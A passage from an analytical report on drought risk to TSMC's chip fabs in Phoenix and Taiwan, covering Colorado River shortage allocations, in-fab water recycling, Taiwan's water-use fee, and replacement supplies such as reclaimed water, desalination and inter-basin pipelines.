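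Only the total cut of 1.25 million acre-feet is firm. The states have not yet completed the agreement that would divide it among them. If they do not sign it, the Secretary of the Interior will divide the cut "in accordance with applicable law", which favours California.

*Arizona Lower Basin Plan Implementation*, a June presentation by the Arizona Department of Water Resources, includes the canal operator's preliminary estimates. The canal normally diverts 1.67 million acre-feet. A cut of 760,000 would leave 910,000, or 46% less, though the canal would lose slightly less if some of the cut fell on other users along the river, as it may. Evaporation and other losses take 75,000, and the operator has found 60,000 from wells near Yuma and from Lake Pleasant, its own reservoir. That leaves about 895,000 to deliver.

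The older block receives its full 68,400 acre-feet. The tribal pool gets 301,000, or 90% of normal, and the cities' pool 526,000, or 86%. The farm pool gets nothing. These percentages imply that users ranked below the tribes and cities absorb about 580,000 acre-feet of the 760,000 acre-foot loss, and the extra supplies cover 60,000. The rest falls on the cities, which lose 86,000, and the tribes, which lose 33,000. Without the extra supplies, the operator had expected to cut the cities by 20%, which explains why some towns still give that figure. NPR, for instance, reports that Gilbert will lose 20% of its allocation.

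Phoenix gets about 40% of its drinking water from the canal, 58% from the Salt and Verde rivers and 2% from groundwater, according to the City of Phoenix's *Phoenix Calls for New Federal Funds, Basin-Wide Action Following Colorado River Decision*. If the city lost 14% of its canal water, its total supply would fall by about 5.6%. This estimate is rough because Phoenix may hold canal water in more than one pool. *Arizona hit hardest by Colorado River cuts* (Iversen, 2026) puts the canal's share nearer 30%, which would make the loss about 4%.

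| Stage | Normal year | 2027, if the states sign | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Basin states | 7.5 million acre-feet | 6.25 million | 17% |
| Arizona | 2.8 million | 2.04 million | 27% |
| Canal's diversion from the river | 1.67 million | 0.91 million | 46% |
| Cities' pool on the canal | about 0.61 million | 0.526 million | 14% |
| Phoenix's total supply | 100% | about 94%, before replacement | about 6% |

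If Phoenix passed a 5.6% cut on evenly, TSMC's first fab would lose about 1,000 of its 18,000 tonnes a day. But the site is in north Phoenix, which NPR says relied largely on Colorado River water until recently. If all the fab's water came from the canal and took the full 14% cut, the fab would lose about 2,500 tonnes a day. Either loss is much less than TSMC's planned treatment plant would save, though the plant will not start until a year after the cuts begin. The fab needs about 5,300 acre-feet a year, only 1% of what the cities' pool will still receive from the canal.

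The city plans no such cut for now. It says the federal decision does not require mandatory restrictions on customers, and that it will use stored water and other backup supplies as needed. It is still working out what the reductions mean under its own drought plan.

### What replaces the water, and who pays

Stored groundwater is the main replacement. Since the 1990s a state agency, the Arizona Water Banking Authority, has put spare Colorado River water underground and kept credits for it. Under state law, how each credit can be used depends on where the money for it came from. Credits bought with property taxes must go to the canal operator or its city customers in a shortage, "to the extent necessary to meet the demands" of those cities. The agency's lawyers and the cities have disagreed over whether that phrase means replacing every acre-foot a city loses or only what the city needs to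 cover its actual use.

How long the credits last depends on how much of the cities' demand they replace. In 2023 the agency modelled the Phoenix area's credits and found that replacing 20% of projected city demand would use them up in about 20 years, while replacing all of it, with the canal empty, would use them up in about four. After a public dispute, the agency agreed to replace 100% of the cities' losses, but for only one year, NPR reports. Oro Valley, a town near Tucson, nevertheless expects stored water to cover its gap in both 2027 and 2028, according to De Leon. The agency cannot pump the water itself, so a city gets little from its credits unless it has enough wells or an arrangement with someone who does.

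Phoenix can also bring water from the Salt and Verde rivers. It spent about $300 million on a 12-mile "drought pipeline", finished in 2023, that carries this water north to areas that used to depend on the canal. But much Salt River water is legally tied to particular land in and around the older city, which doesn't include TSMC's site. To supply the north, Phoenix has to use water without that restriction, such as its share of the extra storage gained by raising Roosevelt Dam in the 1990s. The amount available depends on how much water the rivers have carried.

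Some utilities lease water that has higher priority in a shortage. The private company EPCOR supplies Anthem, just north of Phoenix, with canal water leased from the Ak-Chin Indian Community. That water has stronger legal protection than the cities' pool, and the 2027 cuts will not affect it. A fab's utility could do the same if a tribe with senior water rights were willing to lease its water.

Customers will pay for most of this. De Leon reports that Oro Valley does not expect to save money by receiving less water, because the canal's running costs stay the same and are spread over fewer acre-feet. In Gilbert, which needed new wells quickly, bills have roughly doubled since 2024. Taxpayers and groundwater users paid for the stored credits years ago. Phoenix wants federal money for its next projects, including a plant costing more than $359 million that will turn sewage into drinking water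 from 2029. The states also hope the federal government will contribute $354 million towards the extra water they have promised to leave in Lake Mead. A higher water price matters much less to a fab than an interruption in supply would.

### If the states do not sign, and after 2028

The three states' draft had gone to the federal government by 4 December 2026, according to *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (Hager, 2026). Large farm and city water agencies in California still disagreed about the cuts. The outcome matters more to Phoenix than the difference between 14% and 20%.

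If the agreement failed and the government applied the 1968 ranking strictly, California would keep its 4.4 million acre-feet and the canal would take the whole cut of 1.25 million. The canal would lose three quarters of its normal diversion, and its deliveries would fall to about 400,000 acre-feet. That loss is close to the 77% cut that federal officials considered in January, according to a statement by Governor Katie Hobbs that Iversen quotes. After the older block received its share, tribes and cities would have roughly a third of their normal water, and Phoenix would be short by about a quarter of its total supply. Nevada would probably take a small part of the cut, which would reduce these losses slightly. Even so, Phoenix would need several times as much replacement water each year as it now plans for.

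A signed agreement would protect the canal only through 2028. The two-year guidelines are part of a ten-year framework, and the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* says that the rules under it will usually run for two years at a time until 2036. The framework allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year across the three states, or 40% of their normal share. Under the government's July proposal, the states would divide half of such a cut by their own plan, and priority rights would govern the rest (Yu, Pineda and Peterson, *Arizona, California and Nevada would share cuts under federal proposal*, 2026). Arizona's water director warned that cuts on this scale could "effectively dry up" the canal (Arizona Water News, *Director Buschatzke Opening Statement on Arizona Filing a motion to intervene*, 2026).

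The current terms could also tighten early. If forecasts show Lake Mead falling below 1,010 feet above sea level within a year, the government must consult the states and tribes about further action.

Nevada has sued over the framework, and Arizona asked to join the case in October. *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the canal's operator did the same. A court could send the framework back to the government, but that would not add water to the reservoirs. Anyone counting on Arizona's chips beyond 2028 should plan for the possibility that the canal's supply will shrink drastically, and closely examine how much of north Phoenix the city could serve without it.

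### When governments set the ranking aside

Officials often depart from the formal ranking, and chipmakers have usually benefited. During Taiwan's 2021 drought, the government stopped irrigation across large areas and compensated farmers, while fabs in the science parks kept most of their tap water. Article 19 allows this, but how early to stop irrigation and how much to ask of factories first were political decisions. South Korea has reassigned a hydropower dam to a fab cluster and, for strategic industries, treats certain permits as granted if a local authority does not reply by a deadline. Phoenix lists semiconductor manufacturing among the "nationally important industries" that its water planning supports, although its homes and factories have the same legal claim on the canal.

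The Colorado River plan departs from the legal order of priority. Sarah Porter, a water policy expert at Arizona State University, told Iversen that California had agreed to take large cuts sooner than the law requires. This made it much more likely that water would keep running in the canal. Axios' *Feds announce Colorado River cuts for Arizona* (2026) called the plan probably the best case for Arizona, at least for now. In return for the cuts, California gets two settled years and avoids a court fight over the river, but it has no obligation to make the same offer in 2029.

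Protecting a fab this way also requires other users whose water can be taken. Taiwan can still do this in most years because irrigation uses far more water than the science parks. On the Central Arizona Project, the pool of water for farms absorbed most of the earlier cuts and will be empty in 2027. The next cut will fall entirely on tribes and cities, and Phoenix would have to supply its fabs by taking water from its other customers, pumping its wells or drawing on the Salt River.

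## Recycling water inside the fab

A fab can take less water from its supplier, though it cannot change the supplier's water-rights priority. TSMC's fabs already meet about two thirds of their gross water use with recycled water. Recycling a larger share gets harder because each use leaves contaminants that the fab must remove before using the water again.

### Making ultrapure water

Fabs purify water in a series of steps, which engineers call a treatment train.

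| Step | How it works | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtration | Water passes through sand, activated carbon and often a fine membrane | Mud, larger particles, chlorine, some organic matter |
| Reverse osmosis | Pumps force water through a membrane that holds back most dissolved substances | Most salts and metals, bacteria, larger organic molecules |
| Ion exchange | Resin beads swap charged impurities for the components of water | Remaining salts and metals |
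| Ultraviolet light | Lamps break up organic molecules and kill bacteria | Traces of organic matter, living microbes |
| Degassing | A vacuum draws gas out through a membrane | Oxygen, carbon dioxide |
| Final polishing | Water circulates through more resin, more lamps and a very fine filter | The last ions, fragments and particles |

The order of the treatment steps matters. Activated carbon removes chlorine early because chlorine would damage the reverse osmosis membranes. Ultraviolet lamps break organic molecules into carbon dioxide and charged fragments, so engineers put resin after the lamps to capture the fragments. *Advances and Applications of Hollow Fiber Nanofiltration Membranes*, a review of filter technology, describes a common arrangement for chip factories in which reverse osmosis removes most of the contaminants. A filter much finer than the first then catches the remaining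 microbes and nanoparticles.

Engineers check the purity of the treated water by measuring how strongly it resists an electric current, since dissolved salts conduct electricity. *Semiconductor manufacturing wastewater challenges and the potential solutions via printed electronics* puts the minimum resistivity at 18 million ohm-centimetres, thousands of times the value for typical tap water. Uncharged organic molecules barely affect this reading, so fabs must measure organic carbon separately.

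Reverse osmosis also produces waste brine. If three quarters of the water passes through the membrane, the remaining quarter has about four times the original concentration of salt. This brine is little more than salty tap water, and a fab can use much of it in scrubbers without further treatment.

### Where the used water goes

The first rinse after an acid bath contains a lot of acid, while the last rinse may be cleaner than tap water. If both ran into one drain, the fab would have to treat all of the water as dirty. Fabs therefore give their machines several drains and separate the water by what is in it. TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* lists 39 types of used liquid, nine recycling systems and 13 kinds of wastewater treatment. The company keeps hydrofluoric acid, other acids and polishing slurry separate from one another. It also turns some concentrated waste into products, including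 sulphuric acid and bars of copper and cobalt.

Fabs send their cleanest rinse water back to the start of the treatment train, where it is easier to purify than tap water. Dirtier water goes to scrubbers and cooling towers after simpler treatment. TSMC's fabs also treat wastewater from the scrubbers for reuse, and use bacteria to break down organic waste in water before recycling it. They send what remains to the science park's treatment plant.

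Cooling towers and scrubbers can use only a limited amount of recycled water. Once they have enough, a fab that wants to recycle more has to restore dirtier water to ultrapure quality. TSMC Arizona seems to be near that point. Its recycled water now goes to chillers and air scrubbers, according to AZ Big Media's *Managing Arizona's most precious resource* (2026), and the company is building a plant to treat industrial wastewater to ultrapure standards.

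In the last stage, a fab can put the brine through further membranes at higher pressure, then evaporate the rest and condense the vapour as clean water, leaving little but wet salt. Engineers call this near-zero liquid discharge, and TSMC plans it for Arizona. The process takes a lot of energy. Boiling away a tonne of water needs more than 600 kilowatt-hours of heat. Industrial evaporators reuse most of that heat but still typically need tens of kilowatt-hours a tonne, compared with a few for reverse osmosis.

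### What the published rates measure

| Site | Reported figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, company average | 86.7% in 2019, 86.2% in 2025 | Process water, probably without cooling water |
| TSMC, company total | About 68% in 2025 | Recycled water as a share of gross use |
| TSMC Arizona | 65% now, 85% planned for 2028, 90% as the goal | Apparently the whole site, including cooling |
| Intel, Chandler, Arizona | More than 100% in 2021 | Fresh water "returned and restored" |

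TSMC's process-water recycling rate rose to 90.3% in 2023, then fell for two years to slightly below its 2019 level. The share of gross water use that the company recycles also fell, from about 72% in 2023 to 68% in 2025. New fabs, which use a lot of water during start-up, account for at least part of this.

If the 65% figure for Arizona includes water recycled into the chillers, as AZ Big Media's description suggests, it should be compared with TSMC's company-wide figure of 68%, not 86%. The Phoenix fab would then be about average, and its planned 85% would be well above what TSMC achieves across its fabs today.

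A forecast in Axios puts the combined water use of three TSMC fabs in Phoenix at 16.4 million gallons a day, of which the city would have to supply only about 4.2 million. That 74% cut is almost exactly what TSMC projects for its first fab, and both forecasts fit a rise in recycling from 65% to about 91%. The 4.2 million figure therefore depends on near-maximum recycling at all three fabs, but the recycling plant under construction serves only two. TSMC says it can expand the plant.

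TSMC's 65% target for 2030 is for what it calls "water positive" achievement, which is the reclaimed water it buys, the desalinated water it pays for and the water it restores to nature, divided by the water it takes in. The company reached 21% on this measure in 2025. AZBEX confuses the target with a recycling rate when it reports that TSMC is aiming to recycle more than 65% of the water at its facilities worldwide.

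Camacho (2023) writes in *Water*, an article for a regional promotion body, that Intel returned and restored more than 100% of its fresh water in Arizona in 2021. Such a count can include treated wastewater sent back to the city and conservation projects elsewhere, so a fab could exceed 100% and still need a large daily supply. Intel's capacity to treat water for reuse is more relevant during a drought. Its Chandler site can treat up to 9.1 million gallons (34,000 tonnes) a day, but calculating a recycling rate would also require the site's gross water use.

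Singapore is harder to compare because recent reports describe effort and spending rather than recycling rates. CNA's *Semiconductor firms, data centres in Singapore step up efforts* (2026) covers chipmakers' attempts to use less water. Ang (2026), in *Nearly $100m to be pumped into municipal, industrial water solutions*, reports that the government is putting close to S$100 million into water research, including a new research facility for treating used water. Many fabs there buy municipal reclaimed water, so a fab with a low recycling rate could still be well protected from a dry season.

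### What limits recycling

Some small organic molecules pass through the treatment train. The best known is urea, which comes from sewage and fertiliser. *Powdered activated carbon (PAC)-assisted peroxymonosulfate activation for efficient urea elimination* explains that activated carbon and reverse osmosis remove urea poorly, and that ultraviolet light hardly breaks it down. Isopropyl alcohol, which fabs use to dry wafers, causes similar problems in recycled rinse water. Fabs can still reuse water containing urea if they add a chemical step to destroy it, as TSMC does, though this adds cost. TSMC also found that the reclaimed water it buys contains much less organic carbon and salt than tap water, which let it cut chemical use in its purifiers by more than 20%.

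Chipmakers widely use PFAS, a group of very durable synthetic chemicals, and filtering them out of wastewater does not destroy them. TSMC installed activated carbon filters for PFAS wastewater at all its existing fabs by 2025. The filters remove 95% of the PFAS on average, and the captured PFAS stay on the carbon until someone treats or burns it. Membranes also leave PFAS in the brine. A fab that discharges almost no liquid therefore ends up with PFAS in its solid waste.

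Salt sets a firmer limit on recycling, because evaporation leaves it behind. If a fab takes in 100 tonnes of water and evaporates 80, the remaining 20 contain all the salt, at five times the original concentration, along with the acids and alkalis the fab has added. Calcium and magnesium then form a crust on membranes and pipes. In *Ultrapure Water Production by a Saline Industrial Effluent Treatment*, Hernández Miraflores, Hernández Gómez and colleagues (2025) dosed salty wastewater from canned-food production with a chemical that slows this crust before reverse osmosis. Phoenix has harder water than Taiwan, which Orion gives as the main difference between the new Arizona plant and the Taiwanese design it follows.

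Reclamation plants are also large and expensive. Intel's covers 12 acres and TSMC's will cover 15 (about 6 hectares), and that much land is hard to find in a crowded Taiwanese science park. The water company Veolia won contracts worth €243 million to supply one chipmaker with ultrapure water and wastewater treatment, according to WaterTech Online's *Veolia secures semiconductor fab water contracts* (2026).

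The direct savings are small by comparison. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists NT$11.2 billion of capital spending on conserving resources such as water, but only NT$84 million saved that year by water-saving measures in Taiwan. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the spending may cover other resources and plants that were not yet running. Still, the spending was more than 100 times the savings, which suggests that lower water bills are not the reason to build. SEMI attributes low investment to high upfront costs, long payback periods and underpriced water.

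In Phoenix, the benefit to the region is also smaller than the cut in withdrawal. The fab's wastewater now goes to the city's sewers, and Camacho says Greater Phoenix reclaims more than 89% of its wastewater. When TSMC starts recycling that water itself, the city will have less to reuse. The change will still leave more drinking water for other customers during a Colorado River shortage.

### Taiwan's fee on heavy users

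Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs introduced a water consumption fee in February 2023. It applies from November to April, the dry half of the year, to sites that use more than 9,000 tonnes in a month. Farms, schools and hospitals are exempt. The standard rate is NT$3 (about 10 US cents) for each tonne of tap or river water above the threshold. A company pays NT$2 if its verified recycling rate falls within the official range for its industry, and NT$1 if it exceeds that range. The rate for groundwater is NT$3 regardless of how much the company recycles.

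The ministry halved the fee until 30 June 2025, so under the 2023 terms the full rates now apply. Companies can reduce their bills by up to 60% by using outside reclaimed water or desalinated seawater, or by investing in new supplies and water-saving equipment. Water recycled inside the plant doesn't count towards the reclaimed-water discount, because it already earns companies the lower rate.

TSMC's Taiwanese fabs take about 299,000 tonnes of tap water a day, or 54 million tonnes over the six months. Before any discount, the company would owe about NT$54 million at the lowest rate and NT$162 million at the highest. Even the larger amount is less than 2% of what it spent on saving resources in 2025.

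Permission to build probably matters more to chipmakers than the water fee of NT$3 a tonne, because a company with full order books has far more to lose from a delayed fab. TSMC has committed to using reclaimed water at its newest fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. Its annual report lists its environmental review commitments as a business risk, because trouble obtaining reclaimed water could delay advanced production.

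### Whether high recycling leaves a fab with less to cut

A fab that has already saved most of its water may find it hard to save more in an emergency. Water planners call this demand hardening. It matters most when authorities order every large user to cut by the same percentage, because a careful user has fewer easy savings left than a wasteful one.

Suppose two fabs each have a gross water use of 50,000 tonnes a day and lose 11% of it, mostly to evaporation, as TSMC does on average. One recycles 65% of its water and the other 88%, and the government cuts the supply to both by 20%.

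| Tonnes a day | Fab recycling 65% | Fab recycling 88% |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 17,500 | 6,000 |
| Evaporation and other losses | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Wastewater discharged | 12,000 | 500 |
| A 20% cut in supply | 3,500 | 1,200 |
| Truckloads of 20 tonnes to replace the cut | 175 | 60 |

The fab that recycles 65% of its water could in principle make up for the whole supply cut by treating more of the 12,000 tonnes of wastewater it discharges. The fab that recycles 88% would still be 700 tonnes short even if it reused all its wastewater, so it would have to evaporate less, make fewer wafers or bring water in.

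The wasteful fab's advantage is mostly theoretical, because it can treat more wastewater only if it has spare equipment. TSMC's treatment plant in Arizona will take about three years to build, far longer than companies usually have to prepare for a drought. Without spare equipment, the wasteful fab has to find almost three times as much water as the efficient one. A 10,000-tonne storage tank would meet the wasteful fab's full needs for about 14 hours and the efficient fab's for 40.

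A fab that halved its wafer starts would not halve its water use, because it would still need water to cool its clean rooms and clean its air. TSMC's *2024 Sustainability Report* notes that new plants use a fixed amount of water even before they start formal production.

TSMC as a whole is closer to the wasteful fab in this example than its 86% process rate implies. It discharges about two thirds of the water it takes in, and it is still finding savings. New measures saved 2.5 million tonnes in 2021 and 6.7 million in 2025, or about 3% and 4.5% of withdrawal. About 61% of the 2025 savings came from recycling more wastewater. These savings took months of engineering work, though, and a rationing order can come with much less warning.

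Under its drought plan, TSMC voluntarily cuts its water use by 5% at Taiwan's green alert level and by 7% at yellow, the same cut that industry accepted in 2026. At orange and red, it plans to cut use by 7% to 20% and start using water trucks. If the supply to its Hsinchu plants fell by 20%, and they saved 7% and trucked in the other 13%, they would need about 640 loads of 20 tonnes a day. Even with recycling, replacing lost water in Hsinchu is a serious task because so many fabs share one supply.

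The case for a low withdrawal is stronger in Phoenix. The cut in canal water planned for 2027 could reduce the first fab's supply by up to about 2,500 tonnes a day at its present withdrawal. With recycling at about 90%, the loss would be about 640 tonnes a day, or 32 truckloads. The fab would have almost no wastewater left to recover, but the city could replace that much water from its wells.

High recycling makes a fab more dependent on its own treatment plant. If the new Arizona plant stopped, the first fab would fall back on its existing system and need about four times as much water from the city, possibly during a shortage. TSMC installs backup units and early-warning systems in its wastewater treatment to reduce that risk. Phoenix would still need to keep enough water and pipe capacity in reserve to supply the fab at its old rate.

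## Supplies that do not depend on the season's rain

Even a fab that recycles 90% of its water needs a fresh supply every day. If the rivers run low, its supplier can reuse treated sewage, desalinate seawater, bring water from another river basin, or pump from an aquifer that filled up in wetter years. Utilities and fabs can also drill emergency wells and store water in tanks. The smallest of these sources can supply one fab for a few hours and the largest can supply a city for several years, but the large ones take years to build.

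### Reclaimed water

Reclaimed water starts as sewage or industrial wastewater. After ordinary treatment, a second plant cleans it again, usually with fine filters and reverse osmosis, until factories can use it. It is useful to fabs in a drought because people keep washing and flushing toilets when it doesn't rain. It usually reaches fabs through its own pipes, so an order to ration tap water does not directly reduce the supply.

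Within Taiwan, Tainan has gone furthest in reclaiming water. TSMC opened its own reclaimed water plant in the science park there in September 2022, starting at 10,000 tonnes a day. The plant was expected to reach 36,000 by 2026, according to The Diplomat's *How Water Scarcity Threatens Taiwan's Semiconductor Industry*, but TSMC now expects 30,000 by 2028. The city runs three more plants with a combined capacity of 61,000 tonnes a day. It expects this to rise to 88,000 in 2027 and 136,000 in 2031 (莊, 2026, *安平再生水廠二期擴建工程動土 預計116年7月完成通水*). The largest of the three, Anping, delivered 41.9 million tonnes to the science park between April 2023 and October 2026. That is an average of about 32,500 tonnes a day, or 87% of its present capacity.

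Reclaimed water cut the use of city water at TSMC's Tainan fabs by 31%, according to the company's *2024 Annual Report*. In Kaohsiung, the Qiaotou plant is to send 25,500 tonnes of reclaimed water a day to TSMC's newest fab in the city, more than all the tap water the company used there in 2025.

Reclaimed water is also fairly cheap. Anping's expansion will add 22,500 tonnes a day for NT$1.53 billion, and the city expects to finish it in July 2027, nine months after breaking ground. Over 15 years of full output, the expansion will cost about NT$12 a tonne before running costs. A plant on a new site would cost more, because Anping already has its sewage works and a customer. Treated sewage contains far less salt than seawater, so purifying it typically takes only around one kilowatt-hour a tonne.

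The supply of reclaimed water can fall during a drought because households that use less water produce less sewage. Suppose a plant turns 80,000 tonnes of sewage a day into 60,000 tonnes of reclaimed water. If that is all the sewage its treatment works receives, a 10% cut in household use would reduce the plant's output by about 6,000 tonnes a day. If the works receives twice as much, the fab's supply would not change. Rotating shut-offs, the third stage of Taiwan's rationing rules, would reduce the flow of sewage much more sharply than voluntary saving, and would come when fabs most needed reclaimed water.

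Some reclaimed-water plants are too far from TSMC's fabs to supply them directly, so since September 2025 the company has had an exchange arrangement with factories near the Rende plant in Tainan. Those factories use reclaimed water, and TSMC counts the volume, 0.8 million tonnes in 2025, towards its own total. The exchange leaves more tap water in the shared system but gives TSMC no additional supply line, so in a shortage the company would depend on the utility to allocate it the water saved.

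Singapore uses reclaimed water as part of its national supply. Its water agency, PUB, collects used water through a single sewer system, purifies part of it into NEWater, and pipes it to fabs and other factories. NEWater can meet up to about 40% of national demand, and in dry periods PUB also adds some to the reservoirs. Engineers from Taiwan's Water Resources Agency visited in November 2022 to study how Singapore contracts for desalination. Their report covers the NEWater visitor centre and the Keppel Marina East plant, which can treat reservoir water when it rains and seawater when it doesn't.

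### Desalination in Taiwan

Taiwan has little desalination so far. The Water Resources Agency's survey counted 24 plants at the end of 2024, all but three of them on outlying islands. Together they made 10.4 million tonnes that year, about 28,500 a day. The government plans much bigger ones on the main island:

| Plant | Planned output, tonnes a day | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu | 100,000 | Under construction, due in 2028 |
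| Tainan | 100,000, later 200,000 | First phase approved in 2023 |
| Chiayi | 100,000 | Awaiting final Cabinet approval, due in 2032 |

The Hsinchu plant will take in up to 304,000 tonnes of seawater a day through a pipe more than a kilometre long. It will filter the water, force it through reverse osmosis membranes and return about 204,000 tonnes of brine to the sea. The fresh water will then travel 9.7 kilometres to a purification works and join the ordinary tap supply, according to the agency's Cabinet-approved plan, *新竹海水淡化廠工程計畫* (2023).

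In 2025 TSMC signed up for another 136,000 tonnes a day of desalinated water, more than the whole Hsinchu plant can make. Once that water enters the public mains, it mixes with everyone else's. Unless the contracts or the ministry give subscribers priority, a rationing order would cut TSMC's supply along with its neighbours'. The Hsinchu plan left company subscriptions for a working group to discuss after the plant was finished.

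The Hsinchu plant is already late. A 2021 government supply plan scheduled it to be running in 2024, but a June 2023 briefing for contractors put the first trial water in April 2027. A progress presentation from the agency's northern branch gives a completion date of 11 March 2028. More can go wrong at Chiayi, where the transport ministry must first reclaim land from the sea, a private company must build the plant and run it for 25 years, and the state water company must lay the pipes. *搶救南科嘉義用水！首座大型海淡BOT案過關 2032年起日供用水10萬噸* (張, 2026) puts the cost at NT$28.7 billion, more than twice Hsinchu's budget for the same output. The Chiayi plant is due to start supplying water in 2032, and TSMC's new packaging plants there may well need water sooner.

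Electricity, not rain, limits a desalination plant's output. The Hsinchu plan caps output at 1.5 million tonnes a month from June to September, half the limit for the rest of the year, because rivers are usually full then and electricity demand is highest. The cap makes sense in a normal summer, but the drought of 2020–21 began with a summer in which the typhoons did not come. In a year like that, the cap would reduce supply by 6 million tonnes, about two months of TSMC's tap water in Hsinchu, unless officials lifted it. The loss would matter more because the operators intend to use river water first and desalinated water to keep the reservoirs high, so the plant is most useful before anyone knows that a drought is coming.

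The operator may also cut output for a few hours when the grid is short of power. A blackout would stop the plant, but it would stop the fabs as well. A long power shortage, for example in a blockade, could do more harm if the government kept the fabs running and left the water plants short of electricity. The operator also has to reduce output if the salt level around the outfall stays too high after repairs.

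### Electricity and cost per wafer

The contractors' design for Hsinchu needs 3.69 kilowatt-hours per tonne of water, against a contract limit of 3.89, according to slides published by 水利署, the Water Resources Agency. Reverse osmosis uses 2.66 of the 3.69. The total excludes the pumps that deliver the water, which would use about 0.4 kilowatt-hours per tonne for every 100 metres they lift it.

TSMC's first Arizona fab takes in about 18,000 tonnes a day. A plant as efficient as Hsinchu's would need this much electricity to supply it:

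18,000 tonnes × 3.69 kWh ≈ 66,000 kWh a day, or a steady 2.8 megawatts

Desalinating the 150,000 tonnes of water a day that South Korean planners allow for a very large fab would take about 23 megawatts. Large advanced fabs draw something like 100 megawatts or more themselves, so desalination would add perhaps a tenth or more to the electricity bill of a fab that size, and a few per cent for one that uses much less water.

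The Hsinchu contracts allow a rough estimate of the cost. Taiwan News reported that the engineering firm CTCI won a NT$17.7 billion contract to build the plant and run it for 15 years. Construction accounts for NT$7.27 billion, which leaves about NT$10.4 billion for running it. The monthly caps allow 30 million tonnes a year, so over 15 years:

- running costs: NT$10.4 billion ÷ 450 million tonnes ≈ NT$23 a tonne
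- construction: NT$12 billion ÷ 450 million tonnes ≈ NT$27 a tonne

The construction figure is based on the government's whole budget, including the pipeline into the city. The total cost is about NT$50, or US$1.50, a tonne. It would be lower if the plant lasted 30 years, but interest or long spells at low output would raise it. If the operating contract excludes electricity, the total would be nearer NT$65.

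At TSMC's average of 10 tonnes of water a wafer, desalinated water would cost about US$15 per wafer. At 27 tonnes, the highest estimate for the first Arizona fab, it would cost about US$41. Both figures overstate the added cost, because desalinated water would replace tap water that the fab would otherwise buy. Advanced wafers sell for many thousands of dollars each, so a chipmaker can easily afford desalinated water, but getting a plant built before the next drought is much harder.

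### Pipelines between basins

Taiwan's pipelines already move far more water than its desalination plants make. During the 2026 drought the authorities sent 232,000 tonnes a day to Hsinchu from elsewhere, according to Taipei Times, which is about a third of that region's normal supply. Two newer links are larger still:

- The Da'an–Dajia pipeline joins two river systems in central Taiwan and can add 255,000 tonnes a day. It opened on 25 July 2026, as 張 (2026), in *打通「珍珠串」關鍵！大安大甲溪聯通管正式啟用 中部每日新增25.5萬噸供水*, reports.
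- The Shimen–Hsinchu pipeline will bring up to 300,000 tonnes a day of untreated water from a reservoir in Taoyuan. 謝 (2026), in *石門新竹聯通管貫通提前1個月完工 陳金德：強化桃竹苗供水穩定*, gives June 2028 as the target and reports that crews broke through the key tunnel a month early.

Officials have been vague about when the whole network will be ready. In June 2026 President Lai Ching-te said the government was close to completing its plans to link the reservoirs, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said at the same event that a month earlier he had wondered whether to start using water trucks. In October a senior official hoped to finish the network in two to three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan aims to finish water pipeline network in 2-3 years* (2026). Even a short delay can matter, as when the Da'an–Dajia pipeline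 opened about a month later than planned, after heavy rain had eased the drought.

A pipeline helps only if there is water at the other end. If two regions each had a severe drought one year in ten, and their droughts were unrelated, both would be dry only one year in a hundred. If their droughts always coincided, the pipeline would be useless whenever it was needed. Taiwan is somewhere in between, because a summer without typhoons affects the whole west of the island. In early 2026 the worst shortfall in rain was south of a line from Hsinchu to Yilan, so the north had water to spare. In 2021, reservoirs kept falling to record lows from Taoyuan, where the Shimen reservoir is, southwards.

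The Da'an–Dajia pipeline has the same problem in a smaller area. It links two neighbouring rivers that both supply Taichung, and the 2026 drought affected the city as well as the reservoir at one end. The pipeline can still balance the two systems when one has more water in storage. Long pipes are also exposed to earthquakes, and the Hsinchu treatment works must have enough capacity to treat the water arriving from Shimen.

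### Water underground and in tanks

Arizona and Kumamoto both keep reserves underground, but in very different ways. Arizona's reserve is stored Colorado River water, for which the state's water bank and the cities hold credits. They put some of the water into shallow basins, where it soaked down to the aquifer. They also supplied canal water to farmers to use instead of well water, and earned credits for the groundwater left unpumped. A credit holder can often pump the water from a different place in the same managed area, which can lower the water table around the new well even if the groundwater basin as a whole is in balance.

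The stock would last the Phoenix area for years, but the cities could not refill it while the river was short.

JASM, TSMC's subsidiary in Kumamoto, put 8 million tonnes of water back into the aquifer in 2025 through its recharge scheme, more than twice what its first fab takes in a year. The surplus helps everyone who uses the aquifer, but JASM has no stored credits that would let it pump more in a dry year. The scheme works best for keeping the water table up in wet years.

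Drought wells are the quickest source to add because crews can drill one in weeks, as Taiwanese chipmakers did in 2021. The 2021 supply plan for Hsinchu counted on 50,000 tonnes a day from using river water and groundwater together, half of what the desalination plant will make. Pumping costs little, but users all draw on the same aquifer at once, and heavy pumping has made land sink along Taiwan's west coast.

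Tanks can cover interruptions in the water supply but are too small to cover a drought. Offsetting a month-long 20% cut to TSMC's Hsinchu supply would take about 600,000 tonnes of water, or 60 tanks of 10,000 tonnes each.

| Source | Size | Time to build | Electricity per tonne | Cost per tonne | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed water | 10,000–60,000 tonnes a day per plant | Under a year to expand, several for a new plant | About 1 kWh | About NT$12 plus running costs | Less sewage, or polluted sewage |
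| Desalination | 100,000 tonnes a day per plant | About 4 years, plus planning | 3.7 kWh | About NT$50 | Power shortages, summer caps, brine limits |
| Pipelines | 255,000–300,000 tonnes a day | Several years | 0.4 kWh per 100 m of climb | Mostly construction | Drought at both ends, earthquakes |
| Stored groundwater | Years of city supply | Decades to fill | 0.4 kWh per 100 m of lift | The stored water plus pumping | Too few wells, no water to refill it |
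| Drought wells | Up to 50,000 tonnes a day in Hsinchu's plan | Weeks to months | 0.4 kWh per 100 m of lift | Low | Falling water table, sinking land |
| Tanks | Hours of one fab's needs | Months | Almost none | High, because they sit idle | Running empty |

### How much of TSMC's demand this covers

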